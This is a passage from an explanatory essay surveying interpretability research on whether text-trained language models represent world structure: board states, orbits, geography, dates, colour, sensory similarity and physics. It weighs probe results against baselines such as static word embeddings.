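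The probe results and this failure are compatible. A probe fitted to a very large number of positions can find the board in the hidden states, but a network given only 100 examples extrapolates from whatever it groups together most readily. Vafa and colleagues found that networks tended to group different boards that allowed the same next moves. This grouping helps predict the next move, but it doesn't help count which player has more discs.

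Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) partly revised the orbit result in *From Kepler to Newton*. They traced some of the problem to how the original model received positions. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, so at the start of training it treated neighbouring positions as no more alike than distant ones. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to tolerate its own small errors.

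What their networks learned then depended on how much of the past they could see. With 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions the results reversed, and the R² for force rose to about 0.999. A standard approximation shows why:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

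A network given only two positions can't fit an ellipse to a long curve, so it has to compute the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. The network given more positions made better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

So a network that fails to find Newton's law may still have a good model of something. But Liu and colleagues used simpler data, and their probes showed only that the force could be decoded from their networks, not whether the networks could apply it to new problems.

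This result suggests that the world alone doesn't determine which concepts a learner forms. The two kinds of network had the same world and the same training objective, but one mainly encoded ellipses and the other mainly forces. For a single orbit, the ellipse would fit the theory of natural latents better, because any reasonably long stretch reveals it. The force changes from moment to moment, and the law behind it becomes the shared fact only when you compare many different systems.

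Sutskever has since described a related weakness in language models, saying in a November 2025 interview that they "generalize dramatically worse than people" (Patel, 2025, *We’re moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*).

### From transcripts to sentences

The Othello experiments refute the general claim that a system trained only to predict symbols can learn nothing but surface statistics. They don't show how often prediction leads to a world model in ordinary text, where the conditions are much less favourable. An Othello transcript includes every move, so it determines the board exactly, and 20 million transcripts describe a world of 64 squares. Ordinary text gives a much less complete record of everyday settings such as kitchens.

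But text has an advantage over transcripts because people explain things in it. Newton's law of gravity appears in many textbooks, so a language model can inherit the concept from people instead of discovering it from orbits. The orbit model's failure is therefore a poor guide to what language models know about gravity, but it is a reason for doubt about fields where nobody has yet written down the law.

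Some experiments bring the same questions closer to language. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, used transcripts of conversations with young children that include notes about what was happening. They gave each word two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech. At first, nothing in the network connected the "book" that a child took from her mother with the "book" that someone mentioned.

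During training, the network learned to connect each word's scene token with its spoken token. It predicted the spoken token for "book" better after the scene token for "book" than after the scene token for "toy". At first, the size of this effect across words closely followed how often the two tokens had appeared near each other. Later the effect kept growing while that correlation weakened, so simple co-occurrence can't fully explain it.

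Much of the processing that connected the scene token to the spoken word took place in the middle layers, in attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. Wu and colleagues identified heads that carried information from the scene token to the point just before the spoken word. Switching off about seven of them raised the average prediction penalty from 4.77 to 5.62, while switching off the same number of random heads left it almost unchanged. An LSTM, an older type of network that compresses everything it has read into a running summary, hardly learned the connection.

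The scene in this experiment is made of words, and Wu and colleagues accept that the experiment can be seen as a study of how symbols become bound to one another. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's terms, that is relational grounding, not referential grounding. A second version replaced the notes with image features from a network trained without text. The same kind of heads appeared, though the effect was smaller. This version links words to pictures, but its model is no longer text-only.

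Large text-only models also encode layouts that they haven't described. *Autoregressive Mosaics* (2026) tested eight such models on drawing pictures by writing code. Before a model wrote any code, a probe could partly predict which cells of the picture the model would fill, and its predictions were better than those made from the prompt text alone.

Lepori and colleagues tested whether models can use a layout like this. They assigned unrelated words to the squares of an invisible grid and gave language models the words in the order a long random walk visited them, so adjacent words in the text were neighbours on the grid. The models' hidden states gradually came to reflect the grid. When the text continued directly, the models usually predicted a word that could come next. They did much worse when the walk appeared in a user's message and they had to answer after a few formatting tokens,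 even though their hidden states reflected the grid just as well.

In a harder task, the models saw examples of a rule, such as "go two squares down", and had to apply it to a new word. On a four-by-four grid, the openly available models were right about 40% of the time at best. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some scored above 75%. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, leading models of 2025 that reason at length before answering, did better than the open models when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. With the coordinates listed, the Gemini models scored close to perfect.

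These models could therefore apply the rule, but they struggled to use a layout that they had to infer. Newer models may do better, and a layout that first appears in a prompt is harder to infer than one described in thousands of training documents. Still, much everyday spatial knowledge appears in text in this indirect form, because people write that they went from the kitchen into the hall and rarely give coordinates.

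## Reading places and dates out of language models

Places and dates are a good test for models trained on ordinary text, because every city has a known latitude and longitude but most sentences about it mention neither. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a map of the world from Llama-2, a family of text-only models from Meta.

Their two main datasets held the names of 39,585 places, from Los Angeles to the Caspian Sea, and 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000. They ran each name through the model, saved the hidden state at the name's last token, and fitted linear probes to predict the coordinates or the year of death. Because each hidden state has 4,096 to 8,192 numbers, they used ridge regression to keep the probes from fitting noise. It chooses the weights W that minimise

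‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²,

where A contains the hidden states and Y the true coordinates or years. The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily.

Gurnee and Tegmark also tried four narrower datasets. These are the R² scores on names that the probes hadn't seen:

| What the probe predicts | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinates, whole world | 0.88 | 0.91 |
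| Coordinates, United States | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Coordinates, New York City | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Year of death, historical figures | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Release date, songs, films and books since 1950 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Date of news headlines, 2010–2020 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

The scores rose through the first half of the network's layers and then levelled off. When Gurnee and Tegmark plotted the predictions for the whole world, the continents were easy to recognise. They concluded that language models have "basic ingredients of a world model", though not a full model of causes and effects.

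They also pointed out a weakness in their own evidence. Suppose the model has a separate signal for each country, which switches on for any place in that country. A probe could multiply the French signal by France's latitude, the Japanese signal by Japan's, and so on, then add the results. This would produce a fairly accurate map, but the geometry would come from the probe's training data, because the model itself would represent only which country each place is in.

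To check this, Gurnee and Tegmark removed one country at a time from the probe's training data. The probe usually put the missing country in the right direction but not the right position. They called this weak evidence for a real map, because a hierarchy of labels, such as regions and continents, could produce the same result.

### The same test on word vectors

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with static word embeddings in place of Llama-2's hidden states. The vector for a name was simply the average of the vectors for its words, so no network processed the name at all. On the same places and people, these averages reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, depending on the set of embeddings. (The paper reports similar results for published claims about pain and emotion.)

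The vectors contain no coordinates, but many words are closer to the names of places in one region than in another. The names of eastern places have vectors closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while those of western places are closer to "ucla" and "purdue", two American universities. The names of southern places are closer to "mozambican" and "dengue". A probe can add up many small differences like these to estimate where a place is. The symmetry in word counts that arranges the months in a circle can also arrange places roughly as on a map.

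Averaging words is a crude way to represent a name, because it can't separate Paris in France from Paris in Texas. So Barenholtz also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own fixed vector, trained to predict the words around links to that article. These entity vectors did much better:

| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, people |
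| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

(These scores cover only the names that have an entity vector, which were easier for every method.)

By R², the entity vectors match Pythia-2.8B, an older language model, on places and nearly match Llama-2-7B on people. But R² is a generous measure here, since Pythia's typical error on places is less than half that of the entity vectors. The two can have the same R² only if Pythia also makes some very large errors, because squaring the errors gives the largest ones most of the weight. An error of 2,448 km is about the distance from Paris to Moscow, while 758 km is a little less than the distance from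 Paris to Berlin.

The entity vectors also have two advantages over Llama-2. Each vector already stands for one particular Paris, while Llama-2 has to infer which Paris is meant from the name. The vectors were also trained on Wikipedia, which supplied the list of places. Barenholtz therefore presents them as proof that fixed associations can support this much decoding, not as a fair comparison with a language model. Showing this is enough to undermine the inference from a high R² to a world model.

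### Getting every order wrong and scoring 0.97

Most of the differences in latitude between the world's cities are differences between countries, so a probe that gets the countries right will score well whatever it does inside them. Here are six cities with their latitudes rounded to the nearest degree, and the predictions of two imaginary probes:

| City | True latitude | Probe A | Probe B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
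| Oulu, Finland | 65 | 60 | 77 |
| Helsinki, Finland | 60 | 65 | 72 |
| Milan, Italy | 45 | 41 | 33 |
| Naples, Italy | 41 | 45 | 29 |
| Kitale, Kenya | 1 | −4 | 13 |
| Mombasa, Kenya | −4 | 1 | 8 |

Probe A swaps the latitudes of the two cities in every country. Its errors are 5, 5, 4, 4, 5 and 5 degrees, and their squares sum to 132. The true latitudes average about 34.7, and their squared deviations from that average sum to about 4,337. R² is therefore 1 − 132/4,337, or 0.97, even though the probe puts Helsinki north of Oulu, Naples north of Milan and Mombasa north of Kitale. A probe that gave both cities in each country their average latitude would score 0.99.

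Probe B gets the order and spacing right within every country, but it places Finland and Kenya 12 degrees too far north and Italy 12 degrees too far south. Its R² is only 0.80.

We can measure order within countries by subtracting each country's average from both the true values and the predictions, then correlating what remains. Probe A scores −1 and Probe B scores 1. A probe whose predictions depend only on the country scores 0.

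Barenholtz ran the same kind of test on the real data. Guessing that each place is at the average position of its country's places gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any language model's score. Guessing the year someone died from the century alone gives an R² of almost exactly 1. Within countries, Llama-2-7B's predictions had a correlation of 0.35 with the true latitudes and 0.23 with the true longitudes, compared with 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe. Within centuries, no correlation was above about 0.14. Most of Llama-2's advantage over the word vectors came from putting places in the right country and people in the right century.

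The difference between country and position matters for concept convergence. Treaties and wars produced France's borders, and writers constantly mark them by mentioning the French language, French laws and French football clubs. A model that sorts places by country has probably inherited a human grouping. The distance from Strasbourg to Munich doesn't depend on those borders, and few people write it down. But the success of word vectors isn't by itself evidence that they inherited human groupings, since simple word counts can also recover things that nobody spelled out, such as the order of the months.

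### What the language model adds

Llama-2 may have more information about positions within countries than the low correlation there suggests. Ridge regression fits the probe to reduce the total squared error, and nearly all of that error is between countries, so getting Milan and Naples in the right order would barely improve the fit.

Another result supports this reading. Barenholtz removed everything in the hidden states that a linear formula could predict from the country, then fitted a new probe to what remained. Overall R² fell to about zero, as expected, but the correlation within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Removing the structure shared with the GloVe vectors as well reduced these correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39. So Llama-2 contains a fair amount of information about where places are within their countries, and most of it isn't in the averaged word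 vectors, at least not in a form that a linear formula can find.

The same method added very little for historical figures, whose correlation within centuries stayed at 0.13. Still, the probes that Gurnee and Tegmark trained on narrower datasets did well within a single country and a single lifetime, with an R² of at least 0.80 for the United States and 0.79 for release dates since 1950. Barenholtz didn't rerun these probes, and they might have the same problem at a smaller scale, with states and decades in place of countries and centuries. The low scores for New York City suggest that the detail does have a limit, although many of the places in that dataset are obscure.

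Llama-2's advantage over static embeddings also depends on processing the name. The vectors that enter the network, averaged over the whole name, predict location about as well as static embeddings do, with an R² of 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude. The rest of Llama-2's accuracy comes from later layers, which combine the pieces of the name and retrieve what the model learned about it in training. These results don't show whether the later layers retrieve a position or a longer list of associations.

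Barenholtz then removed whole continents from the probe's training data, one at a time. Every method now did worse than always guessing the average location, with R² between −0.03 and −0.94. When the Americas were missing, Llama-2's typical error in longitude was about 150 degrees.

This is a serious failure for a supposed map, but the test is also very hard. Without the Americas, the probe's training data includes hardly any places far west of Greenwich, so the probe has to extrapolate well beyond that data. Longitude also jumps from 180 to −180 in the middle of the Pacific, which no linear formula can fit. A model could therefore represent places accurately on a globe and still fail. In *there is a globe in your llm*, jacob_drori looks for each place's x, y and z coordinates on a globe, which don't have this jump.

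Dates don't wrap around, and the language models did a little better on them than the static vectors. When Barenholtz removed whole blocks of history from the data used to fit the probe, Llama-2-7B reached an R² of 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while all the static vectors scored below zero. This is some evidence of a timeline that extends beyond the periods used to fit the probe, though not an accurate one.

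Barenholtz recommends that anyone who decodes a property from a language model also report how well static embeddings do on the same items. It would also help to test items whose location conflicts with their associations. For example, a museum in Turin has one of the world's great collections of Egyptian antiquities, and a probe that relies on associations should place the museum too close to Cairo.

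Recent work shows why such a baseline is useful. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) covers commercial models that turn a whole text into one vector. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues subtract the vectors of late texts from those of early ones to get a direction for time, and rank other texts along it. This puts US State of the Union speeches from 1988 to 2019 in fairly accurate order. But a speech about the Soviet Union and one about social media use different words, so averaged word vectors might sort them too.

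### Changing a place's coordinates inside the model

Researchers can test whether a model uses the information a probe decodes by editing the hidden states and checking whether the output changes, as they did with the board state in Othello-GPT.

Gurnee and Tegmark ran preliminary tests on single neurons, the individual units inside the network. One neuron in Llama-2-7B tracked the release dates of songs, films and books. When they fixed this neuron at different values, the model gave different decades to complete a sentence saying that a work "was written in 19". Switching off a neuron that tracked location made the model worse at predicting "Europe" in sentences about the continent's oldest cities and tallest volcanoes.

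Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, edited the hidden states of two smaller models, GPT-Neo and DeBERTa. They used a probe that predicts a city's coordinates, and adjusted the city's hidden state in small steps until the prediction was closer to the true location, or further from it. In one experiment, a separate classifier predicted the city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer. Its accuracy improved when they moved the state towards the true coordinates, fell when they moved it away, and didn't change when they added random noise. When they moved Tokyo's hidden state towards Buenos Aires, the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan and China fell, but not by enough to change its prediction.

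Chen and colleagues also had GPT-Neo complete the sentence "<city> is located in the country of". Moving the hidden state towards the true coordinates raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while moving it away cut accuracy by about 50 points, to nearly zero. They suggest that the model was already close to its best, so better coordinates couldn't help much. But a large enough shift can also damage a hidden state in ways unrelated to geography, so the small improvement is cleaner evidence than the large loss.

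A model could name a place's country correctly with only a list of countries. The probe reads latitude largely through the country, so an edit that changes the latitude will usually change the country signal too. These experiments are evidence that the model uses what the probe reads, but they don't show that the probe reads a map. A better test would be to edit the model's representation of Strasbourg to move it 100 km east. If the probe reads a map, the city's distances to other cities should change, while its language and currency stay the same.

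Dates give clearer results. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) shifted Llama-2-13B's hidden state for the philosopher Karl Popper along a direction associated with birth year. As the shift got larger, the birth year the model gave for him changed from 1902 to 1929, 1957 and 1968. Across 100 people, the rank correlation between the size of the shift and the stated year was 0.84. For longitude it was only 0.55.

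However, editing one property also changed the model's answers about others. For Llama-2-13B, the average correlation was 0.85 for the intended property and 0.58 for the rest. Some of this makes sense, since a person born later will usually die later. But Heinzerling and Inui suspect that part of the direction encodes something more general, such as the difference between small and large numbers.

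*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) found two separate versions of the same date in language models. The researchers gave models openings such as "In 1960 there" and checked whether the next verb was in the past tense. The year at which the past tense stops being more likely shows what the model implicitly treats as the present. In one model, OLMo2-7B, a single direction in the hidden states controlled the tense, so replacing the value along that direction with its value from another year changed the verb's tense.

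A person who learns that it is 2035 will say so and start using the past tense for 2030. Specifying a different year in the prompt changed the models' stated year 94.6% of the time, but changed the year at which they switched tense only 1.7% of the time. The models had something like a timeline, but nothing that tied their stated year and their choice of tense to the same point on it.

### What a map should support

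A map lets you answer questions that nobody had in mind when drawing it. If you know only that Strasbourg and Brest are in France and Munich is in Germany, your best guess is that Strasbourg is closer to Brest than to Munich. On a map you can see that Munich is less than 300 km from Strasbourg, while Brest is about 900 km away.

Small models have done badly on even simpler questions. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3 8B on places and people from the database Wikidata. With the best prompt, the model gave the right latitude, to the nearest degree, for 72% of places. Probes could also read latitudes from its hidden states with an R² above 0.8. But when asked whether one place was further north than another, the model was right at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When asked who was born first, it was right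 about 75% of the time.

Edits to the hidden states followed the same pattern. Moving a person's hidden state along the birth-year direction often reversed the answer about who was born first, while moving a place's hidden state along the latitude direction had little more effect than moving it in a random direction. So the model could recall latitudes, and a probe could read them, but the model hardly used them to compare two places, as you would expect if it stored them as a list of facts.

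Asking about points that have no name is a more direct way to look for a map. In *how does a blind model see the earth*, a 2025 post, a writer called henry gave language models the coordinates of points across the globe and asked whether each was on land or water. Each point was a separate question, so a model's earlier answers couldn't influence its later ones. The smallest version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 answered "land" for every point. When plotted, the answers from a version with 7 billion parameters formed a few smooth blobs, and those from larger models formed recognisable continents. The larger models included Llama 3.1 405B, which has no image input.

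The smooth blobs matter because a model that had only memorised the coordinates of cities should produce spots of land around them. But commenters pointed out that Wikipedia gives coordinates for many places, and that a model could fill in the gaps by assuming that a point halfway between two land points on the same parallel is probably land too. This is simple spatial reasoning and goes beyond recalling a list, but it may draw on stored coordinates that have little connection to what the model learned from stories about Siberia or the Sahara. One commenter objected that the test could just as easily underestimate a model, because many people who can sketch a world map would struggle with latitudes and longitudes.

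The detail is still much worse than the outline. *GPSBench* (2026) gave models coordinates and asked them to identify the place:

| Model | Country correct | Province correct | City correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5% | 72.9% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 81.1% | 61.2% | 12.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 48.9% | 3.6% |

Naming the right city is harder partly because there are so many to choose from. These models date from 2025, and later ones may well do better. When the researchers shifted the coordinates slightly at random, accuracy changed little, which they took as evidence of real geographic knowledge. This result does rule out a simple lookup of exact coordinates. But a small shift usually leaves a point in the same country, so a model interpolating between memorised points nearby would also stay accurate.

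Models also have trouble combining geographic knowledge with other knowledge. *Around the World in 24 Hours* (Holtermann, Röttger and Lauscher, 2025) tested eight open chat models on questions about 289 cities in 37 time zones. Most did well on questions that needed only reasoning about time, but poorly on questions that required connecting a time with a place.

In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026), Chu, Wang and colleagues separate memory from generalisation more carefully. They trained three recent models on descriptions of neighbourhoods from Airbnb listings in Los Angeles and London, leaving out whole areas of each city. A model could describe the locations it had seen from memory, but it would have to use what it knew about the surroundings to describe a location in a missing area.

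The result depended on how the model received the location. Coordinates written as text worked best for places in the training data, because an exact string of digits is a good label for memorizing a place. For areas left out of the training data, the models did better with a continuous encoding, a list of numbers designed to preserve distance. Distance is hard to see in written coordinates, since 33.99 and 34.01 are close together on the ground but share few digits. The training descriptions were the same in both cases, so the continuous encoding helped the models learn how places relate to one another without additional text.

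## Colour, size and physical behaviour

Encyclopaedias list the latitudes of cities, but few writers mention how similar a lemon's yellow looks to a lime's green. Colour similarity is therefore a test of how much a model learns about the perceptual world from text.

### Colour words on a map of colour

Colour scientists describe human colour vision with a three-dimensional map called CIELAB. Its axes run from dark to light, from green to red and from blue to yellow, and the distance between two points roughly matches how different the colours look. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared this map with the hidden states of three text-only models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA.

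The study used a survey in which 51 speakers of American English named each of 330 colour chips. It placed a word such as "violet" on the map by averaging the positions of the chips that people called violet. It represented the word in a model by averaging the hidden states from 366 simple sentences containing it, such as "the skirt is violet". Every colour word went into the same sentences, so differences between the averages had to come from the words themselves.

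They then compared the two arrangements with RSA, using the 18 most common colour words and Kendall's τ. This measure is based on questions such as whether red is more similar to orange than blue is to yellow. τ is the share of these questions on which the map and the model agree, minus the share on which they disagree. BERT's best layer scored 0.24 on these sentences, so it agreed with the map about 62% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the colours' positions on the map, the correlation was no longer significant. But static word embeddings scored 0.23 and co-occurrence statistics scored 0.17, so much of this agreement doesn't require a language model.

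Most of the agreement is also coarse. Violet is close to purple, lavender and pink, and far from olive and black, both on the map and in BERT. Abdou and colleagues found no consistent agreement about the order within such groups.

The researchers got much higher scores from a linear formula that predicted each chip's position on the map from the vectors of the names people gave it. If 30 of the 51 people called a chip "blue" and 21 called it "green", its vector was 59% of the vector for "blue" plus 41% of the vector for "green". The score was the share of variation the formula explained, minus the share it explained after the researchers shuffled the chips. BERT scored 0.76 and static embeddings 0.72.

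These scores are little evidence of what the models learned from text, because the survey answers already indicate each chip's colour. Even if every colour word had a random vector, a linear formula could recover the proportion of people who chose each name and estimate the colour from that. The shuffled-chip control doesn't rule this out, because shuffling also breaks the link between the survey answers and the colours. A miniature version of BERT scored 0.73 with the formula but only 0.08 with RSA, and the RSA score wasn't statistically significant. The RSA result is therefore better evidence of what the models learned from text.

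Warm colours such as red and yellow matched the map better than cool ones. Abdou and colleagues connect this with earlier work showing that people communicate warm colours more efficiently, perhaps because the objects they care about are more often warm-coloured, while cool colours more often belong to the background. Colour words that often appear in fixed phrases such as "Red Army" matched less well, and words that describe many different things matched better. Colour words that often appear in plain statements like "the banana is yellow" did not match any better. In a preliminary test, two models that had also learned from images gave similar results.

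### Learning the rest from a few labels

A learner who knew how the hues on the rotated colour wheel were related needed only a couple of labelled examples to name the rest. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tried something similar with GPT-2 and GPT-3, which had learned only from text.

For colours, the prompt listed names with their RGB codes, which give the amounts of red, green and blue light. It included six basic colours and 57 shades from one region, such as the reds. The model then had to name a code from outside that region, such as the one for navy blue. For compass directions, the prompt showed small grids of zeros, each with a single 1. It might label grids "north", "east" and "northeast" according to where the 1 was, then ask about a grid where the answer was "south".

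Web pages contain many tables of colour codes, so a model might simply have memorised the answers. To check, Patel and Pavlick rotated the whole arrangement, which gave the names new codes but kept the relations between them. If you tell a lost hiker that east is "north", she can still work out that "south" must be west. In another control they assigned the names at random, which left no relations to use. The table gives GPT-3's accuracy on words that the prompt hadn't labelled:

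| Domain | True labels | Rotated labels | Random labels | Guessing a word from the domain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left, right, up, down, top, bottom | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% | 0% |

GPT-3's score for colours is more than 40% in the paper's text but 23% in its results table. Rotating the labels hardly affected GPT-3's results, but randomising them did, as you would expect if it was using relations it had learned from text. The GPT-2 models did little better than guessing on directions. GPT-3's scores are low, but it is a 2020 model, and the correct compass direction was among its top three answers 60% of the time.

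The result for directions is more convincing than the one for colours. An answer counted as correct if it was part of the full colour name, so "blue" was correct for "navy blue". The prompt always included "blue" with its code, so a model could answer correctly by copying the label of the code with the closest numbers, without knowing how blue relates to any other colour. This shortcut would also work with rotated labels, because rotation keeps similar codes close together. Patel and Pavlick found the same pattern when they required exact matches, though with lower scores. There is no such shortcut for "south", because nothing in the prompt shows that it is the opposite of "north".

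### Six kinds of sensory judgement

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate how similar pairs of colours, sounds and tastes are. Only GPT-4 had seen images. Each prompt included three human ratings as examples, and the researchers averaged ten answers per pair. The table gives the best correlation with human data for each kind of stimulus:

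| Stimulus | Description in the prompt | Correlation | Model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pitch | Frequencies | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | Decibels | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | Hex codes, as used on web pages | 0.84 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | Speech sounds, such as "b" and "p" | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | Names of flavours | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | Names of instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

The three highest correlations are for stimuli that have a numerical description. A model can tell that two tones are close in loudness by subtracting one number from the other, without needing to know what loudness is like. No such calculation shows whether an oboe sounds more like a clarinet or a trumpet. The score for consonants is better than it looks, because people also disagree about them. Two halves of the human group correlated at only 0.63 for consonants, compared with 0.95 for pitch.

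Subtraction can't fully explain the pitch ratings either. Western listeners hear two notes an octave apart, where one frequency is double the other, as more alike than notes slightly closer together, and the models' ratings also peaked at the octave. This peak may come from music theory, since GPT-4 mentioned octaves when explaining 10 of its 13 ratings for such pairs. But the result didn't depend on looking up exact notes. When the researchers shifted every frequency by a tenth of a semitone, so that none matched a standard note, GPT-4's correlation with people rose slightly to 0.95.

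When the researchers replaced the colours' hex codes with names such as "amber", the correlation fell only to 0.79. It was 0.77 with images of the colours, although those prompts had no example ratings, and 0.53 with only the words that people associated with each colour. GPT-4 improved on the other models by about as much for pitch and taste as for colour, so Marjieh and colleagues doubt that images explain its better colour ratings. But GPT-4 differs from the older models in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of images.

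### Two Russian blues

Russian has separate everyday words for darker blues (*siniy*) and lighter blues (*goluboy*). Marjieh and colleagues gave GPT-4 the hex codes of 330 colours and had it choose a name for each from a list of 15, in English and in Russian. In Russian it divided the blues into light and dark, as Russian speakers do. GPT-4 most often chose *siniy* for 18 colours and *goluboy* for 33, while Russian speakers most often chose them for 29 and 26. GPT-3.5, which was trained without images, made a similar distinction.

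The codes were identical in both languages, so the difference in categories must have come from the language. Marjieh and colleagues suggest that either the language changes how the model represents the colours, or the model has one colour space that each language divides differently. In either case, the model has learned the boundary between the two blues from Russian speakers.

The match with people was far from exact. In English, "turquoise" was GPT-4's most frequent name for 46 colours, but people's for only 15. Its naming also got worse when the researchers described the colours with CIELAB coordinates, although its similarity ratings held up. The researchers suspect it learned to name colours largely from web pages with hex codes.

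### Size, danger and taste in word vectors

A single distance between two words can't capture all the ways things are alike. Tigers and dolphins are both large, but tigers are far more dangerous to people. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, recovered such judgements from static word embeddings by drawing a line from words like "small" to words like "large" and checking where each animal falls along it.

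Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, with "small" at (0, 2), "large" at (4, 2), "safe" at (2, 0) and "dangerous" at (2, 4). The line from "small" to "large" then runs along the first number, and the line from "safe" to "dangerous" runs along the second. If "dolphin" is at (3, 1) and "tiger" at (3, 4), both score 3 for size, but "dolphin" scores 1 for danger and "tiger" scores 4. The McGovern Institute's *What words can convey* (2022) reports a similar result for the real vectors, with dolphins and tigers close in size but far apart in danger and wetness. So co-occurrence statistics are enough to recover the sizes of animals, as they are for the order of the months.

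*Words that make SENSE* (Gupta, Mintz and Thomason, 2026) used word vectors to predict how strongly people connect a word with each of six senses, including the sense of the body's internal state, and with movements of five parts of the body. The ratings came from 3,500 people, and the researchers matched 34,110 words and phrases to vectors. With ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, always guessing the average gives a mean squared error of 0.028. A small neural network reduced this to 0.016, so the vectors accounted for roughly 43% of the variation.

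The errors were smallest for taste and smell, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that text captures these senses well, but small errors alone don't show this. Most English words have little to do with taste, so a predicted rating near zero will usually be close. The ratings also measure only whether a word involves a sense. A model may correctly predict that "lemon" and "sugar" both involve taste without being able to identify which one is sour.

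In a second experiment, the network rated invented words such as "crilollering", and 281 students chose which of seven invented words best fitted each sense or body part. The ratings correlated significantly with the students' choices for six of the eleven categories, most strongly for internal bodily sensations (0.73) and hearing (0.69), but not for touch or smell. So even the spelling of a word carries some sensory information, as English speakers may notice in "glitter", "gleam" and "glow".

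### Knowing a law and predicting motion

A model can state textbook physics, predict how an object will move, or work out a law it was not taught. It can have one of these abilities without the others, and each provides different evidence about the model's concepts.

A model's knowledge of textbook physics is weak evidence of convergence, because the model can learn it from human writing. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, adds that a correct answer to a standard problem doesn't show whether the model reasoned or remembered similar problems.

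*Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning* (Song, Bae and colleagues, 2025) tested how well Qwen3-14B, a language model without image input, could predict physical motion. The model received a short description of a simulated system of three weights joined in a row by two springs, followed by the weights' positions at 32 to 512 past moments. At each new moment, it was given the positions of two weights and had to predict the position of the third. Its predictions improved as the history got longer.

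The data contained positions but no energies. A weight's kinetic energy depends on its mass and speed, and a spring's potential energy depends on its stiffness and how far it is stretched or compressed. Song and colleagues still found individual numbers in the hidden states that correlated with both kinds of energy, most strongly in the middle layers. The correlations were stronger with longer histories and in successful forecasts.

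They also estimated how much each number in the hidden states contributed to the predicted digits. In successful forecasts, numbers that correlated more strongly with energy tended to contribute more. Position showed no such pattern, so the energy-related numbers probably weren't just copies of the input.

This suggests, but doesn't establish, that the model has a concept of energy. The system's total energy stays constant as the weights bounce, so any correlation with it must come from differences between simulations. A measure of how widely the weights swing would also correlate with total energy. Song and colleagues didn't edit the hidden states to see whether changing the supposed energy changed the forecast. The model's failed forecasts also tended to collapse into a nearly flat line, which makes them a poor comparison.

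### Finding a law that isn't in the textbooks

Zhang described three worlds in everyday language and tested whether models could work out their unfamiliar laws. In the first, force produces speed instead of acceleration (F = mv, not F = ma), so a block moves at full speed as soon as someone pulls it and stops when they stop pulling. The second follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavier things fall faster. In the third, called Decay World, every measurable quantity in a closed system shrinks by 1% per second.

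The models were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which are multimodal, so their results aren't evidence about text-only training. In each of five attempts per world, a model had to infer rules from 10 to 12 observations, state them precisely and then use them to predict new cases. Of the 15 attempts in each world, six passed in the F = mv world, six in Aristotle's and none in Decay World.

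These figures partly reflect how strict the test was. In the F = mv world, nine attempts got the physics right, but three of them failed because Zhang judged their lists of rules too disorganised. The test also banned words from standard physics, and one attempt by Claude in Aristotle's world lost marks for calling objects "denser". But some failures were clearly errors in the physics. Gemini reintroduced F = ma in four of its five attempts in the F = mv world, although the observations contradicted it.

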